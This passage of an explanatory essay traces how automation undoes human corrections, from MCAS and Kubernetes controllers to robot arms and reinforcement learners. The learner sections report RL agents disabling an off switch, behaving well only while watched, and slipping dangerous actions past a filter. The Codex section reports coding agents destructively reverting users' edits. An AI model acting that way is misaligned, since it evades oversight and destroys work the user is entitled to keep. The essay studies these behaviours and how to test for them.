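The Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX also moved a stabilizer against its pilots. Boeing designed it to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s when the nose was too high, according to Creedy's *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* (2019). It trimmed the nose down if a sensor showed a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. In October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed into the sea after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. MCAS had relied on a single, faulty sensor, according to the Indonesian accident investigators' *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (KNKT, 2019). Less than five months later, a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia after MCAS again acted on a false reading. That crash killed 157 people, and authorities grounded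 the type worldwide within days, The Independent reported.

Unlike the autopilots at Nagoya and on Flight 006, MCAS had no setpoint for the aircraft's pitch or altitude. It applied a limited amount of nose-down trim when the angle-of-attack reading was too high. If the pilots used the trim switches on their control wheels, MCAS paused and the stabilizer moved as they wanted. But the sensor was faulty, so the reading stayed too high. A few seconds after the pilots released the switches, MCAS trimmed nose-down again and undid their correction.

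Suppose MCAS adds 10 units of nose-down trim each time it activates and the pilots remove 8. After five rounds the stabilizer is 10 units further nose-down, although MCAS has never moved it while the pilots were trimming. If they remove all 10 each time, they keep control but have to repeat the correction for as long as the fault lasts. On the A300, the pilot's push made the autopilot trim nose-up, so he could have ended the conflict by no longer pushing. The MAX's pilots had not caused the first nose-down trim, and leaving the switches alone would not have removed it. They could stop MCAS by cutting power to the electric trim, but they then had to move the stabilizer back by hand.

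## Software that undoes administrators' manual changes

Large online services can run on tens of thousands of servers, too many for administrators to set up by hand. Engineers instead write a description of how the servers should be configured, and a program repeatedly compares it with what is running and removes any differences. Engineers call this a reconciliation loop. If an administrator changes a running server directly so that it no longer matches the description, the program undoes the change, much as the A300's autopilot trimmed against its pilot's push.

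### One cycle in Kubernetes

Kubernetes is a widely used open-source system for running software across groups of servers, called clusters. The documentation page *Controllers* compares Kubernetes' control programs to a thermostat. The setpoint is the cluster's desired state, which Kubernetes stores in a field called the spec.

One of these controllers, the ReplicaSet, keeps a fixed number of copies of a program running. If the description specifies five copies and an administrator deletes two, perhaps to take load off a struggling database, the controller counts the remaining three and starts two more from a stored template. It does this again each time the administrator deletes copies. According to Kubernetes' *ReplicaSet*, the controller replaces copies that disappear "for any reason", including a failed server or routine maintenance.

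An administrator who wants three copies has to change the stored number, which is the command input. The controller then shuts down two copies itself. It identifies its copies by their labels, short tags attached to each one, so changing a label also affects what the controller does.

| Administrator's action | Controller's response | Copies running afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes two copies | Starts two | 5 |
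| Starts two extra copies with the same label | Shuts down two | 5 |
| Changes the label on one copy | Starts a replacement | 5, plus the relabelled one |
| Changes the stored number to three | Shuts down two | 3 |
| Deletes the ReplicaSet but keeps its copies | None | 5, with no replacement if one fails |

An administrator can relabel a faulty copy to take it out of service and examine it while the controller runs a healthy replacement.

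This conflict is milder than the one in the A300 because no hidden correction builds up while the administrator works against the controller. The controller recalculates the shortfall each time, so when the administrator stops deleting copies, the number returns to five without overshooting.

Changing the stored number may not be enough, however, because another program may be controlling it. Kubernetes has an autoscaler that adjusts the number to suit the load, checking every 15 seconds by default, according to Kubernetes. Many companies also run Argo CD, which keeps a cluster matched to a description stored in Git, a system for tracking versions of files. Cloud Native Now's *When Your Cluster Won't Sit Still* describes how a cluster oscillates when the two programs set different numbers. The load rises and the autoscaler adds copies, Argo CD restores the number in Git, and the load rises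 again. Argo CD would presumably reverse an administrator's change in the same way, so in such a cluster the administrator has to edit the file in Git.

### The Reddit outage of August 2016

Reddit went down on 11 August 2016 after one automatic system switched another back on. *Why Reddit was down on Aug 11*, an entry in a university database of outages, summarises and quotes the explanation that Reddit's infrastructure leader posted.

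Engineers at Reddit were upgrading ZooKeeper, which held information about the health of the site's servers. Reddit's autoscaler used this information to decide which servers to run, so the engineers first switched the autoscaler off by changing its configuration by hand. During the upgrade, the package management system, which installs software on the servers and keeps it configured, reversed their change. The autoscaler started up and, in 16 seconds, read the partly migrated data and shut down many of the servers that ran the website, as well as caching servers, which keep frequently used data ready for quick access.

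The site was unavailable for about an hour and a half. After engineers restored the servers, it was slow for another hour and a half while the caches refilled.

Other accounts largely agree. The Register's *Reddit explains outage* (2016) reported that the servers were not running normally until three hours after the outage began, which matches the two periods. It also reported that the engineers had switched off ZooKeeper itself. This is probably a mistake, since both the database and O'Reilly's *Force Multiplier*, a section of the software engineering book *Release It!*, report that they switched off the autoscaler. The database gives the year as 2017, but The Register's report appeared on 16 August 2016.

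The accounts also differ on what the package management system detected. According to the database, the system reversed the change because it detected that someone had made it manually. In O'Reilly's account, it detected only that the autoscaler was off. O'Reilly's explanation is simpler, because a program that compares a server with a stored description will remove a difference without identifying who caused it. Engineers looking back would naturally describe the difference as a manual change, because they had made it.

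Unlike the crews at Nagoya and near Sumburgh, Reddit's engineers had disconnected the automation before working on the system it controlled. But a second controller, the package management system, was set to keep the automation on, so they also needed to pause that system or change its description so that the automation would stay off. None of the aircraft in the earlier cases had a second system that re-engaged the autopilot after a pilot disconnected it.

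The autoscaler then acted on bad data, as MCAS did, and nothing stopped it from removing most of the site within seconds. O'Reilly's *Governor*, from the same book, compares this with the opposite failure, in which a scheduler, to meet a deadline, starts far too many servers and runs up an enormous bill. A governor limits an engine's speed, and a similar limit on how quickly software can add or remove servers would give people time to intervene, as an aircraft's slow stabilizer motor does.

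### Why engineers want automatic repair

Without reconciliation, servers that start out identical gradually become different. An administrator makes a temporary fix on one of them and forgets about it, and months later an update fails only on that server. Slack, the workplace messaging company, used to run the configuration program Chef on every server every few hours. It did this mainly for compliance, to keep its servers in a consistent and defined state, according to Slack's *Advancing our Chef infrastructure safety without disruption*.

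The same process can undo tampering. If an intruder weakens a security setting on one server, the next run restores it, unless the intruder can also change the stored description or stop the program. The next run would also undo an administrator's emergency repair to that setting. A program that accepted every manual change would keep the repair, but also the intruder's change.

Automatic repair both helped and harmed Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, during a single outage. Bernaille (2023) explains in *2023-03-08 incident* that a security update restarted systemd-networkd, a Linux component that manages network settings. When it starts, systemd-networkd deletes any routing rules that are not in its own configuration. This removed the rules that another program, Cilium, had added to direct traffic to and from Datadog's software. More than 60% of the company's servers lost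 their network connections between 06:00 and 07:00 UTC on 8 March.

Amazon's cloud service classified the disconnected servers as unhealthy and began replacing them. By 08:00 it had replaced about 60% of the servers in one region. Many services there recovered quickly, including those that handled web traffic, but the data on the old servers' disks was gone. Google's and Microsoft's clouds left the disconnected servers running, which kept their data intact, but the services on them stayed down until engineers restarted the servers. Datadog at first thought its Google and Microsoft regions were worse off, but later found the Amazon ones much harder to recover because it had to restore or reprocess the lost data.

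### Pausing the loop or changing the description first

The most direct way to protect a deliberate change is to pause reconciliation. Cloud Native Now describes a checklist that experienced Kubernetes operators follow before diagnosing a fault. They suspend Argo CD, hold the autoscaler's setting constant and stop three other automatic systems. The list's length is a weakness, because missing one item can undo the rest, as it did at Reddit. A pause also leaves real failures unrepaired, and someone has to remember to end it.

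Changing the description first avoids these problems, because the loop then carries out the administrator's change and maintains it. But such a change usually has to pass reviews and automated checks, which may be too slow in an emergency. GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, has a faster procedure for severe incidents, described in its *Break-glass*. Staff send the change through a second copy of the description. Afterwards they record who changed what and when, and make sure that the main copy contains the change too. Otherwise, a later update from the main copy could presumably undo the repair.

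The loop must also use the latest description. On 7 July 2023, GitLab's website was unavailable for more than two hours after staff reran an old job in Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a description. The description was 24 days old, according to GitLab's review. Engineers had since added three storage servers correctly, by changing the description. The old version did not include these servers, so Terraform removed them. They were among 617 resources it had marked for destruction. GitLab has since added a check that blocks any description older than the current one.

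A loop will also carry out a description that contains a mistake. In February 2025, engineers at Grafana Labs, another monitoring company, updated a security setting and accidentally changed a default value elsewhere in the description. Kubernetes then destroyed many of the company's load balancers, which distribute incoming traffic among servers. Grafana Labs' *How we responded to a 2+ hour partial outage in Grafana Cloud* (2025) reports that about a quarter of its cloud services were affected for roughly 150 minutes. The company began turning on deletion protection for its load balancers, which prevents the loop from accidentally removing them.

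Some teams have the software report differences and let a person decide what to do. GitLab's *Terraform Broken Main* describes a daily job that compares the company's cloud resources with their description and alerts staff to any mismatch. Staff overwrite temporary changes that are safe to remove, such as an added login key. If a change's author expected to reverse it later, staff first find out who made it. The comparison shows only that the resources differ from their description, so staff have to look elsewhere for the source of the change.

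### Recording who set each value

A stored number does not show who set it, so a change from three copies to seven looks the same whether an administrator or an autoscaler made it. Kubernetes can address this by recording who manages each field, or individual setting, in a description.

With Kubernetes' *Server-Side Apply*, for example, a user applies a description that specifies three copies, and Kubernetes records the user's tool as the manager of that field. The user then turns on an autoscaler that may run between one and ten copies. When the load rises, the autoscaler changes the number to, say, seven and becomes the field's manager. If the user later applies the original description again, Kubernetes rejects the request and reports a conflict. The older method would have set the number back to three without warning the user that this overwrote the autoscaler's change.

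The user can then force the change and take over the field, remove the number from their description and leave it to the autoscaler, or change their own number to 7 and share ownership. If the user removes the number before the autoscaler has written one, Kubernetes resets it to the default of one copy, which could overload a busy service. The documentation therefore suggests leaving the number in place until the conflict appears.

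Kubernetes gives people's edits only limited protection from controllers. It rejects conflicting changes only when a program uses the "apply" operation. The ownership check never blocks an ordinary update, and whoever makes the update becomes the owner of the fields it changes. Even for "apply", Kubernetes strongly recommends that controllers force their changes through on objects they own and manage, because they may be unable to resolve a conflict. The advice is sensible because an unattended program that stopped at every conflict would leave failures unrepaired, but a controller that follows it will overwrite a person's edits to any field the controller sets on those objects.

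Kluctl, a tool for deploying software on Kubernetes, does the opposite by default. According to a post published by Kubernetes (2022), it does not overwrite a field it has lost ownership of unless the user explicitly tells it to. This protects deliberate edits but also leaves accidental ones in place until someone notices them.

Ownership records also may not distinguish an administrator from an automated script. Each program supplies its own name, and the standard command-line tool, kubectl, uses "kubectl" unless the user chooses another, so the two look the same if both use the default. The records also cover only field values, not the deletion of whole objects. The administrator who deleted two of the five copies changed no field in the description, so the controller would still have replaced them.

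Even when software can correctly identify the source of a change, its developers must still decide how it should respond. At Datadog, the Linux component identified which routing rules were not its own and deleted them for that reason. Its developers had added a setting to turn this behaviour off five months after introducing it, but Ubuntu, the version of Linux that Datadog used, left it on by default. If Datadog had turned it off, the component would have left Cilium's rules in place.

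## Robots and reinforcement learners whose actions people change

An administrator can usually find and edit the description that a reconciliation loop follows, but a person standing beside a robot arm seldom has that option. The arm's software plans a path from an objective such as reaching the table quickly. If the arm carries a cup too high or starts to tilt it, the person's quickest response is to push the arm. The software may treat the push only as a force on the arm, or also as evidence that the objective is wrong.

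### An arm that yields and then returns

Impedance control is the most common method for arms that people touch. It makes the arm behave like a spring and damper attached to the planned path. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, used this form of it:

u = K(planned position − actual position) + B(planned speed − actual speed)

Here u is the motor effort, K is the spring stiffness and B is the damping. This is the proportional controller from the earlier arithmetic, with damping added and a setpoint that moves along the path. If K is 200 newtons per metre, a steady push of 20 newtons holds the arm about 10 centimetres off its path. The controller has no integral action, so no opposing effort builds up during the push, and the arm does not lurch the other way when the person lets go.

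After the push, however, the arm returns to its planned path at the point it would have reached by then, because the planned position keeps moving during the push. A person who wants the cup carried lower has to hold the arm down the whole way or keep pushing it.

Some other controllers resist the person outright, and some go limp so that the person can move the arm freely. According to Losey and colleagues, those that go limp also resume the original plan once the person lets go, much as an autopilot returns to its old modes after touch control steering.

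### Treating the push as evidence

Losey and colleagues start from the assumption that people usually push an arm because it is doing the task wrongly. In their model, the person has a reward in mind, a numerical score for how well the task is going:

reward = θ · φ − λ × (size of push)²

The list φ contains features of the motion, such as how close the cup is to the table, and θ contains the weight of each feature. The last term is a penalty for the person's effort. The person knows the true weights, while the robot has only an estimate of them.

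The model then gives each possible push a probability that rises exponentially with how much the push improves the motion under the person's weights. When the robot observes a push, it moves its estimate towards weights that would make that push likely. In this model, treating a push as a disturbance means giving it the same probability whatever the weights are. The push then moves the arm but leaves the robot's estimate of the weights, and so its objective, unchanged.

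The exact calculation is too slow for an arm in motion, so Losey and colleagues approximate it. The software takes the force of the push and bends the planned path in that direction, keeping the two ends fixed. It treats the bent path as the one the person intended, adds up the features along both paths and adjusts the weights:

new θ = old θ + α(Φ of corrected path − Φ of planned path)

Φ is the total of each feature along a path, and α sets the size of the adjustment. The software then plans the best path under the new weights, and the impedance controller follows it. This cycle repeats while the person pushes.

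Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup high above a table, and a person pushes the arm down, accidentally tilting the cup slightly. The numbers here are invented, and α is 1.

| | Closeness to table | Uprightness of cup |
|---|---|---|
| Planned path | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Corrected path | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Difference | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Old weights | 0 | 0.5 |
| New weights | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Suppose also that the arm can keep to its high path or take a lower one that scores 0.7 for closeness and 0.9 for uprightness, but loses 0.1 for its extra length. Under the old weights, the high path scores 0.45 and the low one 0.35. Under the new weights, the high path scores 0.44 and the low one 0.54, so the arm stays low after the person lets go. The push has changed the controller's goal, just as turning the altitude knob changes an autopilot's target altitude.

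The arm still resists the person to some extent. Replanning from wherever the person was holding the arm would have removed the resistance entirely, but Losey and colleagues decided against this because a person who feels no resistance can't tell what motion the software has planned or whether it needs another correction. The resistance is useful only if the person knows what it means, and near Sumburgh the Saab's commander thought the resistance in the aircraft's controls was a sign of damage.

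### Trials with people

Losey and colleagues compared their method with ordinary impedance control in a study of ten people, all with technical backgrounds. Each used a seven-jointed robot arm that carried a cup but started with a wrong objective. The arm tilted the cup in one task, carried it too high in another, and passed over a laptop in the third. Participants attempted each task twice with each controller. The researchers chose the correct behaviour, demonstrated it beforehand and asked participants to achieve it with as little contact as possible.

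With the learning arm, people used significantly less force and spent less time pushing, and the arm's path was closer to the one they had been shown (p < 0.0001 for each). They rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the impedance arm. The impedance arm could not learn, so the gap in ratings is unsurprising, and the reductions in force and time are better evidence that the method helps.

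Participants did not find the learning arm significantly more predictable. One thought that pushing hard enough sometimes made it "fall into another mode" and then do things correctly. This resembles pilots' confusion over modes. A controller that changes its objective when pushed is more useful to the person pushing it, but that person also has to work out what it has learned.

A correction can also change a weight by accident. In the worked example, the person wanted only to lower the cup but also tilted it, which reduced the weight on keeping it upright from 0.5 to 0.4. Losey and colleagues therefore tried a rule that updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. In the example, this rule would leave the upright weight at 0.5 and set the other to 0.4. They tested both rules on a simulated person who tended to pull the arm towards their own body by mistake. That person had to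 correct the arm during an average of 5.24 time steps when the robot updated every weight, and 3.56 when it updated one at a time.

A second study with twelve people gave more mixed results. When the weights for both the cup's angle and its height were wrong, updating one at a time produced a more accurate final objective. When only the height weight was wrong, updating one at a time protected the angle weight but learned the height weight less accurately. In both tasks it made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and people felt they had less to undo. The total force and time did not differ significantly, so the benefit was mainly in what the arm learned.

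Both studies were small, and the arm's software used only two or three features, all easy for a person to understand. The studies show that people can correct an arm's objective by pushing the arm when the software already has the right feature, but not how well this works in a kitchen, where many more things might matter.

### Pushes that teach the wrong lesson

A deliberate push can also mislead the software if it is only part of what the person is doing. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries. A person can push only one arm at a time. Pushing one arm away from an obstacle moves it closer to the other and squeezes the bag, so software that interprets this push on its own learns that the person wants the bag squeezed. The person's next push, on the other arm, would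 show that this is wrong.

The method scores each candidate objective by how well it explains the whole sequence of pushes so far, including the intermediate paths as well as the latest one, given that people also try to save effort. In online and in-person experiments, it recovered people's objectives better than a method that treated each push separately or one that used only the final path.

The problem is harder when the robot has no feature for what the person cares about. Suppose the arm with the two features above passes over a laptop, and someone pushes it aside. If the push changes neither the cup's height nor its angle, the software computes no difference between the paths and leaves the weights unchanged. The arm then returns to its path over the laptop, as it would under impedance control. If the push happens to lower the cup, the software wrongly learns to stay near the table.

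In 2020, Andreea Bobu and colleagues proposed that the robot estimate how well its known features explain a person's push, and learn less from the push when they explain it poorly. This reduces false lessons, but the arm then tends to resume its old plan, so the correction is still lost until someone gives the robot the missing feature. Bobu and colleagues later developed FERL, a method for teaching a new feature. A person moves the arm from places where the feature is strong, such as directly above the laptop, to places where it is weak.

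Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, point out that no movement of a robot can express "Keep the cup away from the laptop", because the preference concerns two objects and not the position of the robot's arm. They let a person leave the robot's motion unchanged and move objects in a virtual scene until the motion becomes acceptable. Since only the objects have moved, the software can attribute the improvement only to that change.

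Ngui and colleagues tested this with a laptop and a cup placed side by side, where only the laptop mattered. From examples of the arm moving away, every model learned to avoid the area around both objects. From edits that moved only the laptop, one of their models learned something close to the intended preference. Two others avoided too wide an area, and FERL did not connect the preference with the laptop at all. They made all the example edits themselves and have not yet tried the method with users, who may edit a scene less neatly.

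### When people decide to step in

The methods above learn mainly from the correction itself. In 2026, researchers at Yale looked for information in its timing, since a person, unlike a gust of wind, usually has a reason to intervene at a particular moment.

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, trained a model to predict when people would intervene to correct a robot arm, using features such as how directly the arm was moving towards its goal. They then used the model to infer where the person wanted the arm to go, by estimating how likely the person would have been to intervene at that moment for each possible goal. These estimates helped identify the goal early in a correction when combined with where the person grasped the arm and the direction of their first movement. The estimates added little when combined with the position where the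 person let go, presumably because that position already showed most of what they wanted.

The timing of interventions can also mislead software that treats every intervention as proof of a mistake. In earlier work, the same group found that people tend to intervene sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when a robot appears more competent.

Wang's further work with Fitzgerald, *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026), used 876 corrections from 120 people who had supervised a robot arm picking up and placing objects. The method assumes that the arm's behaviour becomes steadily less acceptable until the person intervenes, and that the corrected motion is better than what the arm would have done next. The motion before an intervention was more useful than the corrected motion for predicting when the person would intervene, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds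 in the runs used to choose settings. The corrected motion was especially useful for identifying the goal. A model that combined both did well at each task, including with people whose corrections were not in its training data.

This sample is much larger than those in the earlier trials, and it suggests that people correct robots in fairly similar ways. But the researchers tested the model only on recordings, so they have not shown that a robot using it would need fewer corrections.

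### A supervisor who replaces actions

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. In each state it chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to collect more reward. The standard theory describes this as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The theory also assumes that the action the program chooses is the one carried out.

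A supervisor can make that assumption false, for example by braking when a self-driving car in training has chosen to accelerate. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, therefore add one function to the standard model:

P(a | π, s) = the probability that action a happens in state s when the program's policy is π

Without a supervisor, the probability that the program carries out action a is the policy's own probability of choosing a. With a supervisor who always brakes at the edge of a cliff, the probability of braking there is 1 whatever the policy. A model that includes such changes to actions is called a modified-action Markov decision process. Because the probability can depend on the whole policy, the supervisor can also decide whether to step in by checking how the program would behave in some other state. The model also covers unintended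 changes, such as a worn motor that no longer carries out certain commands.

Many learning algorithms keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step they adjust it:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + (1/N)[R + γV − Q(s, a)]

R is the reward just received, and N is the number of times that action has happened in that state. V is the estimated value of the next state, and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Langlois and Everitt analyse three algorithms that use this update and differ in how they calculate V.

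| Algorithm | V, the value of the next state |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | The highest Q of any action available there |
| Virtual Sarsa | The Q of an action drawn from the program's own policy |
| Empirical Sarsa | The Q of the action that actually happens there, after any replacement |

In all three, the action a in the update is the one that happened. If a supervisor replaces "drive fast" with "stop", a poor result lowers the estimate for stopping, and the estimate for driving fast stays the same.

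Suppose a delivery robot can take a detour for a reward of 6 or enter a corridor. In the corridor, driving fast earns 10 and stopping earns 0, but a supervisor replaces nine out of ten attempts to drive fast with a stop. These numbers are also invented, and γ is 1 for simplicity. All three algorithms correctly learn that driving fast is worth 10 when it happens and stopping is worth 0.

The algorithms assign different values to entering the corridor. Q-learning uses the value of the best action there, which is 10, so it prefers the corridor to the detour. Virtual Sarsa uses an action drawn from its own policy, which is to drive fast, and also gets 10. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that is actually carried out, which gives 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, so it takes the detour. The Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa robots, which ignore the supervisor, keep choosing the corridor and earn an average of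 1, although the detour would earn them 6.

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa both converge to the values that actions would have in a world with no supervisor. The proof requires every action to happen repeatedly in every state. If the supervisor blocked all attempts to drive fast, the robot would never learn the value of driving fast. The proof also covers only algorithms that store a separate estimate for each state and action, whereas most large systems use neural networks.

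Empirical Sarsa may never settle on a policy. Langlois and Everitt construct a case in which a supervisor replaces an action only if the program is certain to choose it. The action looks best until the program becomes certain to choose it. The supervisor then starts replacing the action, and it no longer looks best.

Evolution strategies instead try out whole policies and keep changes that increase the total reward, without estimating the value of individual actions. In the corridor example, they too would find the detour. But they would also find any other way of earning more reward, such as a policy that kept the supervisor from stepping in.

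The result for Q-learning depends on which action the training data records. Suppose the data listed the robot's intended action, "drive fast", even when the supervisor had made it stop. The estimate for driving fast would fall to 1, the corridor would also be worth 1, and Q-learning would choose the detour. Even with the same algorithm and supervisor, this data would make the supervisor's replacement of the action look like a property of the corridor, such as a slippery floor.

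*When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) describes *ARC*, a method for refining robots' movements in which the robot starts from an existing policy and learns small adjustments to it. The training data records the adjustment that the robot physically carried out, after the controller has applied its limits. People's corrections determine which kinds of adjustment the robot tries, but the robot does not copy them. It chooses which adjustments to keep based on the reward for the task. A person can therefore guide the robot's search, but their corrections will not change the reward if it is wrong.

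### What the learners did under supervision

Langlois and Everitt built a small test of the algorithms in which the reward has a flaw the program can exploit. The program first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, but 10% of the time it ends up in the one it didn't choose. Completing the task properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Whenever the program is about to act in reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the program loses 3.

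They trained each algorithm 100 times, and every run of a given algorithm ended with the same behaviour. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the test.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
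| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Behaviour the supervisor wants | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa began with the behaviour the supervisor wanted because of the order in which the software broke ties. Training then greatly reduced their rewards, because they learned to attempt something the supervisor always stopped. Empirical Sarsa learned to stay away from the supervisor but did nothing to get past the check. The evolution strategy behaved well in simulation, where the supervisor was watching, but in reality it exploited the flaw.

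Langlois and Everitt call Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably the most desirable here, even though they earn the least reward. Their repeated attempts to exploit the flaw in the reward make it obvious to the supervisor, who can then correct it. This depends on the supervisor catching the attempts. If the check failed, these programs would exploit the flaw as readily as the evolution strategy.

They also used two grid worlds that Jan Leike and colleagues designed in 2017. In one, a supervisor may stop the program before it reaches its goal, unless the program first takes a detour to disable the off switch. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa usually left the switch alone, although individual Virtual Sarsa runs fluctuated during training. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled it.

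In the other world, the program can drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which most of its actions become random. The results reversed here, with Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drinking the whisky and the other two algorithms avoiding it. An algorithm that ignores changes to its actions also ignores the harmful changes. The designer can get the right behaviour in both worlds by recording the executed action when a supervisor steps in and the intended action when the whisky interferes. But the designer must then decide beforehand which changes the program should learn to avoid.

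Leike and colleagues had suspected that an algorithm's response to the supervisor depends on whether it learns about the policy it is currently following, as Sarsa does, or about the best possible policy, as Q-learning does. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it learns about its own policy and still ignores the supervisor.

The three update rules also do not cover every kind of reinforcement learning. In a test with three actions, the environment tended to carry out whichever actions the policy made least likely. The evolution strategy learned to favour the worst action, so that the best one happened more often. The three Q-based algorithms always chose the best action and received less reward. REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient method, split its choices between the best and second-best actions. Policy-gradient methods directly raise the probability of actions that lead to reward.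 Langlois and Everitt left an explanation of the REINFORCE result to later work. Developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods, so the results for Q-learning give little reason to expect those models to ignore interruptions.

### Cancelling, ignoring and avoiding

The autopilots cancelled corrections, and the arm under impedance control also cancels them once the person lets go. Both are examples of disturbance rejection, which begins only after the correction has had some effect.

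Q-learning ignores a replaced action rather than working against the supervisor. When the supervisor stops the robot in the corridor, its software does not build up an opposing effort. But the robot learns nothing from being stopped and will try to drive fast next time, so the supervisor keeps control only while they keep watching.

A program that disables its off switch acts before anyone has corrected it, because it has learned that interruptions lower its reward. The A300's autopilot could not have done this. It responded to errors as they occurred and did not predict what the pilot would do next. Learners have also avoided correction outside toy problems designed to show this behavior. William Saunders and colleagues reported in 2018 that a learner they were training had found inputs that got its dangerous actions past the filter meant to block them.

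The three responses need separate tests, because a system could pass one and fail another. To test for cancelling, a person can make one change and watch whether the system undoes it. To test whether it ignores corrections, they can correct it many times, then leave it alone and see whether its choices have changed. To test for avoidance, they can compare how it acts when a supervisor can step in with how it acts when one can't.

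A program can undo a person's change even if it has no incentive to resist being stopped. Q-learning, for example, ignores the supervisor who replaces its actions, but its policy still specifies an action for every state. If someone moves the program's marker in the grid world back two squares, the policy will move it towards the goal again. The marker will stay where the person put it only if someone changes the reward, or if the software treats the move as evidence about the reward, as the arm built by Losey and colleagues does with a push.

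## Coding agents that revert their users' edits

A coding agent is a language model that carries out a programming task by itself. It reads and edits files, runs commands, checks the results and repeats these steps until it judges the task complete. If the user is working in the same files and changes a line the agent wrote, the agent later finds text it did not expect. It can leave the new line alone, ask the user about it, or restore the old one. Restoring the old line is similar to a grid-world policy moving the marker back towards its goal after someone has moved it away.

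Git, the version-tracking system, has one command that returns a file to its last recorded, or "committed", version and another that does the same for the whole project. Both discard every change made since then, whoever made it, and Git usually can't recover the lost work. An agent that runs either command to undo one bad line of its own can also erase an hour of the user's edits.

### What OpenAI found in Codex

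Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with a new Codex model in February, reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt data-destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the task. Such actions include deleting files, discarding uncommitted changes and overwriting a project's shared history. Even an ordinary request such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can involve one of them, according to the card.

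The user's edit resembles a pilot's push on the control column. It changes the files that the agent is also changing, but not the agent's instructions. The finding is therefore unusually direct evidence that AI agents can cancel a person's changes. The card gives no rate for the behaviour and leaves unclear whether the models destroyed the edits or other nearby data. OpenAI's remedy was to reward the model for leaving users' edits in place, which suggests that reverted edits were the main worry.

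Users sometimes repair a coding agent's mistakes by hand, and an agent that reverts such a repair brings the mistake back. Users may also make edits that don't correct the agent, for example while working on another part of the program. Reverting those edits only loses the user's work.

### Training with a simulated user

OpenAI added a "user model" to the reinforcement learning for GPT-5.3-Codex. This model played the user and made conflicting edits while the agent worked. The agent received a reward if it did not revert them.

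An example with invented numbers shows why this can work. Suppose a user's edit breaks the agent's code. The agent can restore the old text and finish the task 90% of the time, or work around the edit and finish 60% of the time. If finishing earns 1 point and nothing else counts, restoring earns an average of 0.9 and the workaround 0.6, so training favours restoring. If keeping the edit earns another 0.5, the workaround averages 1.1 and training favours the workaround. Any bonus above 0.3 would be enough. The card does not give the size of the real reward or explain how OpenAI combined it with the reward for the task.

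An agent can earn this reward without working out why the user made the edit. Suppose it has made the same mistake in six files and the user corrects one of them. The agent still gets the reward if it leaves that file alone and doesn't fix the other five. By contrast, the software in the robot arm that Losey and colleagues built treated a push as evidence about what the person wanted and changed the rest of the motion accordingly.

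OpenAI also added instructions to Codex's command-line program so that the model would raise conflicting edits with the user before continuing. Under one version of the prompt, the model should ignore other people's changes in unrelated files and work with their changes in files it has recently touched. If it notices an unexpected change that it did not make, it should stop immediately and ask. The user's answer then reaches the agent as an instruction through the command input, whereas the edit had reached it only as a difference in a file. The drawback is that the agent does no work while it waits for an answer, and the user may be away.

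### The scores in three system cards

OpenAI has published scores for this behaviour in several system cards, but it changed how it prompted the models and the measures it used from one card to the next. The numbers below are therefore comparable only within a single card.

For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI developed a new test of whether a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions. A higher score is better.

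| February 2026 card | GPT-5-Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions avoided | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.88 |

The blogger thezvi reported the same rise in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* and noted that the best model still failed 12% of the time. Two months later, OpenAI's next card in this comparison repeated the figures 0.76 and 0.88.

The last step, of 0.12, is larger than the whole improvement from GPT-5-Codex to GPT-5.2-Codex. The training with a simulated user probably contributed, but the added prompting and general differences between the models may have too. OpenAI had also been working on the problem since at least the previous November, when its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) included a section on avoiding data-destructive actions.

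OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) adds a harder test, in which the agent must undo its own changes at the end of a long session while leaving a simulated user's work in place. If the agent has changed twenty passages and the user three, some of them in the same files, resetting the whole project would erase the user's changes along with the agent's.

| April 2026 card | Destructive actions avoided | Perfect reversion | User work preserved |
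|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

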